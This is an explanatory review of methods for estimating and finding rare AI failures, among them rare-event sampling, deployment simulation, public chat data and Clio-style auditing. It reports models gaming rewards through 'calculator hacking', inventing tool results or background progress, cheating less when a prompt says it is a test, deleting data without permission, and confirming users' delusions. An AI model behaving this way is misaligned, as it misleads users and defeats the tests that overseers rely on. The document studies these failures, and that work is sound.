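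RareTrap, the method introduced in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs only *black-box access*, meaning permission to send prompts and read the answers. To estimate how often a model writes an answer of at least 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the tenth that produce the longest answers. It then creates variations of those prompts whose answers are at least as long as the shortest one kept, again keeps the tenth with the longest answers, and repeats this until it reaches the target length. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1.

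Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed three such rounds, after which about 33.5% of the remaining prompts produced an answer of the target length. The estimate was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000, and required 3,700 prompts. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was about 1.3% and required 1,900 prompts. The method only works if the failure comes in degrees, so that prompts can be compared by how close they come to producing it.

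The prompts are 40-token strings that RareTrap selects at random using a second, smaller model. They probably look little like what users type. When the researchers changed the second model, some estimates changed by a factor of up to 100. They warn that their figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method is better suited to comparing several models on the same artificial prompts.

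| Method | Access needed | Cost of an estimate | Reported accuracy | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues: importance sampling from a steered copy | The model's weights, examples of the behaviour | About 500 to 1,000 samples per prompt, after choosing settings | Matches direct sampling down to about 1 in 10,000 | The copy misses some forms of the failure, or the judge does |
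| Reichherzer and colleagues: reversing safety training | Word probabilities from the model before and after training | About 1,000 labelled answers and 2,000 unlabelled ones | 37 of 41 within a factor of three, down to a few in 100,000 | The failure rate does not follow a straight line |
| Yang and colleagues: retraining a copy | The model's weights, a signal that can guide training | 38,400 samples for training, then as few as 128 | Usually within a factor of about 15 for the rarest events, down to 1 in a billion | The training signal misses some forms of the failure |
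| Eshra and colleagues: stepwise selection of prompts | Prompts and answers only | 200 to 3,700 prompts | Agrees with direct sampling in four comparisons | The failure has no degrees; the artificial prompts differ from real ones |

The accuracy figures are not directly comparable because the researchers tested different models on different failures. Most also describe a fixed prompt or an artificial set of prompts, so estimating prevalence would require combining them with a sample of real prompts.

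The need to check estimates by direct sampling still limits all such work. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compares a further method with that of Angell and colleagues. It drew 1,048,576 direct samples to establish a reference probability of 1.24 in 100,000. At that rate, the samples would contain about 13 failures, so even the reference value could easily be off by a quarter.

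### Failures that nobody has named

All of these methods require someone to specify the failure first, whether as a keyword, a length, a piece of unsafe code or an instruction to an AI judge (a language model that labels misbehaviour in transcripts). They can show that a known failure is ten times as common as a developer believed, but they can't estimate how common a failure is if nobody has thought of it. Once Anthropic's staff knew what to look for, they could easily count the test runs in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems, but no estimate of rare behaviour would have helped them before that.

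An altered copy of a model may do something unexpected often enough for a person to notice. Reichherzer and colleagues cite earlier work that used the same kind of amplification to reveal suppressed behaviour. This can help auditors discover a failure, but it doesn't estimate how many remain. Auditing agents, which are AI systems that question another model to find problems, also help with discovery rather than estimation.

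Statisticians do have a way to estimate how much a search has left undiscovered. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on the problem while trying to break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) recounts, and Good published the method in 1953. The *Good-Turing estimate* uses the kinds of thing that have turned up exactly once:

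chance that the next one is a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of observations

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 failures from a random sample of conversations and sorts them into kinds, and 20 kinds have only one example. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is about 20 ÷ 1,000, or 2%.

This works because the next failure is in much the same position as any of the 1,000 already seen. Each of those would have been a new kind of failure to someone who had seen only the other 999 if it was the only example of its kind. That is true of 20 of them, so the next failure has about a 20 in 1,000 chance of being a new kind.

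Multiplying this number by the overall failure rate gives the share of conversations that would contain a failure of a kind not yet seen. If the 1,000 failures came from a million conversations, that share would be 20 in a million. A service with ten million conversations a day would produce about 200 such failures daily. But the estimate doesn't show whether they belong to one undiscovered kind or to hundreds, or whether any of them are serious.

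The estimate also depends on chance, since another sample of the same size might easily have had 15 or 25 kinds with only one example. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimate's bias shrinks in proportion as the number of observations grows, so with 1,000 failures it matters little. Formal guarantees are weaker. A general result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) implies that, for 1,000 observations, the true chance of a new kind exceeds its average over repeated samples by less than about 5.5 percentage points in 95% of cases, which is a wide margin when the estimate is 2%.

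### Applying the estimate to AI failures

Ecologists use the Good-Turing estimate for unseen species and linguists use it for unseen words, but applications to AI failures are few and recent. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* uses it to study why models invent facts, but applies it to items that appear once in the training data, not to kinds of failure.

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of known failure modes in an application grows with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. Under this rule, if the first 1,000 failures revealed 30 modes and the next 9,000 revealed ten more, finding another ten would take a further 90,000 failures. A developer could then find most of the common modes quickly but would keep finding rare ones for a very long time. The paper's only evidence for this is the final totals from existing lists of errors. It acknowledges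 that nobody has yet done the obvious test of counting the modes in larger and larger samples from a single application.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) comes closest to what a developer would need. It calculates an upper bound on the probability of a failure that testing has not yet revealed. The bound is valid at any point during testing, so a developer can keep checking it and stop testing when it is low enough. In the paper's experiments, the bound still held when one session contained several failures and when GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than a clustering program, sorted the failures into kinds.

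The Good-Turing estimate depends on how finely failures are sorted. A developer could treat an invented court ruling and an invented medical study as one failure mode or as two. If finer sorting raised the number of kinds with a single example from 20 to 60, the estimate would rise from 2% to 6% even though the model had not changed. In one experiment, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* groups failures by whether the same repair would fix them. This is a sensible rule for a developer, though people may still disagree about what a repair would fix.

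### Why the sample must be representative

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that observations are independent and come from the same source as the failures it is meant to predict. Public incidents meet neither condition. News of one failure prompts people to report others like it, so fewer kinds of failure appear only once and the search looks more complete than it is.

Failures that nobody can notice cause a larger error. Suppose that half of a chatbot's failures are of kinds that users sometimes report and half are of kinds that they never notice. A researcher collects 1,000 reports, finds 20 kinds that appear only once, and estimates a 2% chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. That estimate is right for the next reported failure. For the next failure, whether or not anyone reports it, the chance is about 51%, because every unnoticed failure is of a kind missing from the list.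 Collecting 100,000 reports would reduce the 2%, but the chance that the next failure is of a kind missing from the list would still be at least 50%.

Red-teaming results have a similar problem. Testers who find a way to make a model misbehave tend to try variations on it, and their prompts are not a random sample of what users send. Testers could use the estimate to judge how likely they are to find something new by continuing in the same way, which may help them decide when to change their approach.

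A random sample of real conversations avoids these problems, provided that its reviewers can recognise the failures. Reviewers can miss the same failures that users missed, such as slightly worse advice to people who write in a dialect. Developers can approximate such a sample before release by replaying real conversations with the new model, though Eshra and colleagues note that this too becomes imprecise when a failure is rare enough.

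## Testing an unreleased model on real conversations

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, it published a forecast of how often the model would break the company's rules in real use. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes how staff took recent conversations with the previous model, had the new model write its own version of the last answer in each, and estimated the share of bad answers. OpenAI already ran many prepared tests before each release, but such tests are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave with ordinary users.

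### Why prepared tests predict real use poorly

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that pre-release tests can poorly predict how a model behaves in deployment because they cover too narrow a range of situations, use deliberately difficult prompts, and can be recognised as tests by the model.

Tests have narrow coverage because they detect only the failures their designers thought of, as OpenAI learned with GPT-4o's sycophancy. Each newly discovered failure needs its own test, which takes staff time.

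Tests that use difficult prompts overstate how often a model misbehaves in real use. One of OpenAI's regular safety tests consists of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave hateful answers to 5.7% of the relevant prompts in this test, but only 0.039% of its answers in real use were hateful, a rate almost 150 times lower. OpenAI warns in its safety reports that such results should not be treated as rates in real use.

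The difficult prompts can also give the wrong idea of whether a new model is better than the last. Suppose two models each fail in 1% of conversations, but in different ones. On a test made up of the old model's failures, the old model will fail 100% of the time and the new one about 1%, although they are equally good. In practice, the share of difficult prompts on which the model helped with violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the rate in real use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 answers.

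*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to classify each one as a test or as real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of prepared tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The tests were usually recognisable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

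A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested when nobody asks, so researchers also look for signs of awareness in its chain of thought. In November 2026, OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a study of six models, which Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarises. They compared a test of whether models respect warnings with roughly similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Depending on the model, the models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real runs.

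All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it detects that it is being watched. The researchers attribute the gap to many runs in which the model misjudged what the test was for. When it correctly inferred that it was supposed to respect the warning, it did so 61.3% of the time. When it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it respected the warning 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took a genuine warning for a trick.

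In another recent test, awareness of being tested made a model look better. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But if awareness can make a model look either better or worse, a developer can't correct for it by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse.

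| Model | Sign of awareness | Prepared tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Classifies a transcript as a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | Writes that someone is testing its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) | 1.2–26.8% of alignment tests | 0.018% |
| GPT-5.2 | Reasons about how people will grade or monitor it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Six OpenAI models | Write that they are being tested | 57.0–83.7% | 4.6–23.5% |
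| GPT-6 Astra | Writes that it is being tested | 41.1–50.6% | Not reported |

The GPT-6 Astra figures come from tests by Apollo Research, an outside group, and appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo thought awareness of being tested was so common that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

Awareness of being tested also seems to be growing. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during an automated audit and linked awareness of the test to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic did not say whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*,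 Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

The chain of thought probably understates the problem. Anthropic notes that Claude Mythos 5 does not always put its awareness into words.

### How the simulation works

Williams and colleagues call their method *deployment simulation*. Suppose a user has asked GPT-5.2 about a rental contract and, after two answers, wants to know whether the landlord can keep the deposit. The method turns this conversation into a test of GPT-5.4 in five steps:

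1. The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, here the question about the deposit, and remove everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
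4. The researchers add any new kinds to the list and settle on fixed instructions for an AI judge, which labels each kind of misbehaviour in the answers. The share of answers with a given label is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same judge labels real answers from the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

Because the conversations are a random sample, the share of bad answers can be used directly as a forecast. With difficult prompts, the researchers first had to estimate how earlier models' test results had related to their rates of bad answers in real use.

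The last step checks whether the forecast matched later measurements, but not whether the judge was right. If the judge misses subtly bad legal advice in the simulation, it will also miss it after release, and the two rates can still agree.

### Results for three releases

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 was the starting point, so the researchers made forecasts for the three later models. They tracked 20 categories, 11 of them for prohibited or harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine covered behavior such as inventing search results or claiming to be working in the background.

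The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts in early March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation, registered new forecasts on 20 April, and first looked at the real results the next day. Their main analysis uses the April forecasts, which they made after the model was in use but without knowing the results.

Deployment simulation's most favourable result was in predicting whether a failure would become more or less common. Nine categories had difficult prompts to compare it with, which gives 27 comparisons over the three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

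Three of the six changes that the difficult prompts missed were in the extremism category. None of the models gave a bad answer to the extremism prompts, so that test could not predict any change, while the rate in real use ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 answers. Without extremism, the simulation would be right about nine of ten changes and the difficult prompts about seven. When the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in 9, so neither did much better than chance.

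The simulation also forecast the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 answers would typically correspond to a real rate of about 7 or 15. The largest errors were far greater. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 include some of the best and worst:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
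|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

(All rates are per 100,000 answers.)

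The forecast that false reports about tools would become three times as common was correct, and could have been very useful. The forecast for emotional dependence would have wrongly reassured OpenAI, because that failure became two and a half times as common.

In March, OpenAI used its forecasts mainly to decide whether anything needed investigating. It would have investigated if the most serious categories had looked much worse, but they did not. The safety report estimated that about 47 in 100,000 of GPT-5.4's answers would break the rules on harassment, and OpenAI expected fewer because its other safeguards would stop some of them. The study later measured 63 in 100,000 in real use. The two rates may not measure exactly the same thing, but the difference suggests that OpenAI was wrong to treat the forecast as a cautious upper estimate.

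### The forecast that nothing will change

The researchers' main hypothesis was that deployment simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming they would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The results did not support this. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score, which measures how surprising the real results were given each forecast, was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

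Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between the two models. The simulation came closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine.

This explanation is partly true by definition, because a category counts as changed when the old rate was a bad forecast for it. The old rate is therefore bound to do poorly in those categories and well in the others. Someone deciding whether to release a model doesn't know which categories will change. If they had trusted the simulation for all 20, their forecasts would have been no better on average than the old rates.

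However, a developer that relied on the old rate would have no advance notice of any increase, such as the rise in false reports about tools. A forecast that is no more accurate on average than the old rate can still be useful as an alarm if false reassurance is rare. The forecasts for emotional dependence and calculator hacking show that false reassurance is still too common.

The evidence that the simulation beats the difficult prompts at predicting exact rates is also weak. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, did not beat either alternative by a statistically significant margin. The April forecasts did clearly better than the difficult prompts (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found mistakes in their analysis. One had made the difficult prompts look worse, and correcting it made the result much weaker (p = 0.047), so they do not count it as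 confirmation. Another, a copying error in one of GPT-5.2's rates, had made the simulation look better in the main comparison. They published all three rounds of results.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its web browsing tool as a calculator and behaving as if it had searched the web, which OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*. For example, it might do this when a user asked for 17% of 2,340. The answer could well be correct, but the user would get a false impression of where it came from. Few users would notice this, and even fewer would complain if the answer was correct. OpenAI regards the behavior as a form of reward hacking, and the GPT-5.4 safety report lists it as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

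Calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study, and the only significant new one that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT across these releases. The researchers later had GPT-5.1 answer old GPT-5 conversations and ran their automated audit on the results. They report that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking before the release. GPT-5's answers did not contain this behaviour, so replaying old conversations with a new model can reveal faults that were absent from the original answers.

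This is still only one success, with a relatively common fault that the researchers already knew about when they ran the test. They describe it as limited evidence that the audit would find other faults. Their third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new misaligned behaviour in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations, and an audit of its real conversations found none. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 would contain about 20 cases. The researchers assumed that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new behaviours. If the audit can't recognise a certain kind of failure, that assumption is false and the 3 in 100,000 limit doesn't apply to that kind.

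For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so OpenAI would have expected the rate to fall by about 85%, but it roughly tripled.

### Where the errors came from

To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer a sample of its own real conversations again. This allowed them to separate two sources of error:

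forecast ÷ real rate = (rate on old conversations ÷ rate on its own conversations) × (rate on its own conversations ÷ real rate)

The two rates in the first bracket come from the same simulation, so they differ only if people talked differently to GPT-5.4 than to GPT-5.2. The second bracket compares simulated and real answers to the same kind of conversation, so any difference comes from the artificial conditions. The two errors can cancel out. If the change in conversations halves the forecast and the artificial conditions double it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

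The artificial conditions caused most of the largest errors. Under fully realistic conditions, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the artificial conditions must account for a factor of at least eight (21 ÷ 2.5). The researchers suspect the main problem was a difference between their software for generating answers and the software behind ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed. Calculator hacking depends on a browsing tool, so it would plausibly be sensitive to such differences. Only a forecast for a later model can show whether the fix worked.

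The real rates also changed over time. In a typical category, a single model's rate varied more from week to week than the rate changed from one model to the next. This may be partly because OpenAI adjusts its models' standing instructions after release. Williams and colleagues had sampled conversations from the old model's whole period of use, and now think it would have been better to use only the most recent ones.

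### Rare failures and missing conversations

OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Failures just below that limit could still occur around 50 times a day in a service with ten million daily conversations. Lowering the limit tenfold would take roughly ten times as many simulated conversations. The researchers suggest instead oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimates for the oversampling, much as importance sampling does for rare answers.

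The study sampled only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, business accounts, conversations with attached files, Codex, and everything that reaches the models through other companies' software, such as an insurer's customer-service chatbot. People who ask for privacy may discuss different subjects, and nobody can tell from this sample whether the model serves them equally well.

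Each test also covers a single answer, so it would miss a harmful attachment that builds up over months of acceptable messages. The researchers saw no meaningful gain from simulating longer exchanges in preliminary trials, but the gain they looked for was in the accuracy of their existing estimates.

### Simulated tools for agents

An agent's next step often depends on files, websites and other programs, which may have changed since the original task. Restoring them all to their earlier state is often impossible, and letting an unreleased model use the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the responses the agent would get from these tools.

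The researchers tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex. To make the invented replies realistic, they gave the second model the record of the original task, the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool replies, and read-only access to some network services. Another model then judged which of two continuations of the same task was real and which was simulated. Without these aids, the judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving both the simulator and the judge, so a fresh judge might do better.

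Newer models seem harder to fool. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI ran the simulation on 54,218 Codex tasks. Astra took 34 actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulated version passed for real only 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate of test awareness was 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models.

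OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that Astra looked better only because it detected that it was being tested, although it could have detected this without mentioning it.

In ordinary chats the problem was much smaller. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of simulated conversations to be tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real ones. According to a reply in an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, also make models suspicious in real use. A simulation with no such surprises might therefore be less realistic than one with some.

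### A public substitute for private records

Outsiders cannot sample ChatGPT's conversations, but they can download WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to OpenAI's older models in return for agreeing to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these chats and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer for every chat.

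Estimates from WildChat differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. When two models were compared, the WildChat estimates correctly ranked which one misbehaved less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimates are accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to detect a modest change between two releases.

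*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examined the results more closely and added two earlier models. It found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often on WildChat as in real use. An outside group could therefore have discovered the habit without OpenAI's help, if it had thought to look for it and had been able to see the model's tool use.

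Outsiders usually can't read a model's full chain of thought, but on average this increased the error only slightly. When the judge could not see the reasoning, the average error across the misalignment categories grew from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. It grew most for answers that conceal uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

WildChat is much worse for work that involves tools and long tasks. In the six categories most closely connected with such work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled chats contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

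Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of those models also appear in published results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Petri's invented scenarios are meant to bring out much rarer and more serious misconduct than ordinary chats. The researchers can't say whether the WildChat test also detects some of that misconduct or whether Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common faults. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, may favour answers from OpenAI's models.

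Only OpenAI could check these estimates, because only it had the private conversations to compare them with. WildChat consists of chats with OpenAI's models, so it may predict the behaviour of Claude or Gemini less well. Anthropic and Google could test this by running the same comparison on their own records.

### When a new model attracts new uses

Replaying old conversations assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the last one. The method worked reasonably well for GPT-5.4, but the models in the study were closely related. Williams and colleagues warn that their results provide little evidence about a model with abilities its predecessors lacked.

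Even rare new uses can noticeably raise a model's failure rate. Suppose that 1% of conversations with a new model involve a use that wasn't possible before, such as managing a bank account, and that the model makes a serious mistake in 1% of those. This adds 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, which is about the rate at which GPT-5.4 helped with non-violent crime. The simulation would predict none of these failures, however many old conversations it replayed.

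Users also adapt to a model over time. They may trust a more capable model with decisions they used to check, so the same wrong answer does more harm even if the failure rate stays the same. They may also find that the new model does something the old one refused to do, and tell others.

A developer could first release the model to a small group and replay their conversations, which would include some of the new uses. But the early users may not be typical, and some uses take months to develop. By then the developer can look for failures directly in real conversations with the new model.

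## Searching records of real use for unknown failures

A developer that keeps records of users' conversations can search them for failures that nobody has reported, but there are far too many conversations for people to read. If a service had ten million conversations a day and each took five minutes to read, about 100,000 people would need a full working day to read one day's conversations.

Developers therefore leave most of the reading to language models. The developers select conversations, at random or because something suggests a failure. An AI judge reads each one and describes anything the deployed model did wrong. A program groups similar descriptions, and people check whether the groups correspond to real failures.

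Grouping the descriptions can reveal patterns that single descriptions do not. If 300 descriptions in a week mention wrong deadlines for tax returns, and nearly all the users live in Portugal, the developer has a pattern to investigate, even though nobody told the judge to look for deadlines.

Deployment simulation includes a similar open-ended search, but each simulated conversation ends with the new model's answer. Records of real use also show how the user reacted.

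### Worsening mood as a signal

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used these reactions. AI judges looked for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then considered whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong that might explain it. These conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

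In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, without asking for confirmation or suggesting a backup, and the user replied that it had wiped out all their data. A judge that saw only the request and the code would have had trouble spotting the mistake.

Another user had just felt a strong earthquake and asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources and confidently named a different earthquake. When the user objected, it insisted several times that there was no evidence of a recent earthquake in the area. In a third conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer of further help instead of taking the obvious next step, though any one of those messages would have looked fine on its own.

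Some discoveries depended on luck, including one that Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". ChatGPT had polished a user's message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges flagged the conversation because the message described its sender as distressed, which they took as a sign that the user's own mood was getting worse.

Selecting conversations in which mood worsens makes the search more efficient, but it may miss most violations. Sheahan gives no absolute rates, so suppose that mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and that 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, the 5,000 selected would include 100 with a violation, and the other 95,000 would include 950.

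The groups of diagnoses reproduced several known differences between models. For example, GPT-5 had more problems with tone than GPT-4o but made fewer false statements. This helps confirm that the judges respond to something real. However, the results matched what people had already said on social media, so they are weak evidence that the method finds faults nobody has complained about. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background and then invented progress. OpenAI also tracks this fault in deployment simulation.

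Sheahan also compared three judges on a mixture of real conversations and red-teaming results in which problems were more common than in ordinary use. Each judge rated the severity of any problem from 0 to 7. GPT-5's ratings were closest to those of human experts, followed by o3's and then o1's, both older OpenAI models. The judges ranked in the same order on F1, a score that is higher when a judge finds more of the real problems and lower when it raises more false alarms. The stronger judges did better mainly because they found more of the real problems. Giving a judge more time to reason also improved its severity ratings, but less than using a stronger model did.

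A developer that keeps its records could therefore search them again with a better judge and find failures that an earlier search missed. But a test in which problems are unusually common does not show how a judge performs on ordinary conversations, where nearly every answer is acceptable.

### Faults that please the user

Searching for worsening mood can find failures that users never complain about, but only if the users react to them. Willison quotes the flattering version of GPT-4o calling a user's joke proposal to sell excrement on a stick "genius". According to the user, it also recommended investing $30,000 in the idea. Someone who had seriously proposed a bad idea would have left the conversation delighted, and the judges would have had no reason to look at it.

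A search based on users' displeasure would probably find many of the actions they regret but few of the false beliefs they adopt. *Who's in Charge?* looked for signs that a conversation with Claude had actually distorted a user's beliefs or actions. Thumbs-up ratings were much rarer than average when a user had acted on Claude's advice and the conversation contained signs of regret, but more common than average when a user had adopted a false belief.

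A search for negative user reactions would miss faults that cause no reaction, and it would flag some good answers, such as a warning that a business plan will lose money. A developer can rely less on users' moods by also giving judges a random sample of conversations. It could also search for unusually delighted users.

### Clio and private conversations

Many users would object to a company's staff reading their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) introduced Clio, a tool that lets Anthropic's staff study conversations in bulk without reading them. Claude summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Clio turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries whose numbers are similar. Claude then gives each group a title and a description.

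Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a language model removes any group whose description still contains private information. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so large samples are cheap to search.

For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum group size, and a few authorised staff can trace a group back to the accounts involved. In one group, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and banned them. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It also ran Clio after this release, because it did not expect its tests to have covered every risk.

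Most of the problems Tamkin and colleagues describe are about users' behavior rather than Claude's mistakes. Grouping conversations by task helps find problems of that kind, but it can hide a fault that occurs in many kinds of task. If Claude invented a source in one of every thousand answers, on subjects from law to cooking, the cases would be scattered across thousands of groups. To find that fault, a developer would have to group the model's mistakes instead, as OpenAI did when it grouped its judges' diagnoses.

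Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Outside safety investigations, Clio also discards small groups of conversations to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. A failure that occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a sample of a million. Even if Clio put all ten cases in a group of their own, it would discard that group under a 50-conversation minimum.

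### Two later studies of Claude

Anthropic has since used the same approach to study Claude's behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* covers 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed conversations irrelevant to disempowerment, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions as none, mild, moderate or severe.

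The most common severe problem was potential distortion of beliefs, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe problems of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

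These conversations typically went wrong when a user described a suspicion, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built a more elaborate story on the answer. Claude seldom invented facts. In one group, Claude used words such as "CONFIRMED" to answer claims that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against the user.

About 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720 in this sample) contained evidence that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and about 0.018% (roughly 270) contained evidence that a user had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Most of the users with distorted beliefs still held them when the conversation ended.

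Reading the groups exposed a mistake by the judge that the total alone would not have revealed. One of the judge's tasks was to flag users who treated Claude as an authority over them, for example by calling it "Master". The results included a sizeable group in which users had instead told Claude to call *them* "Master".

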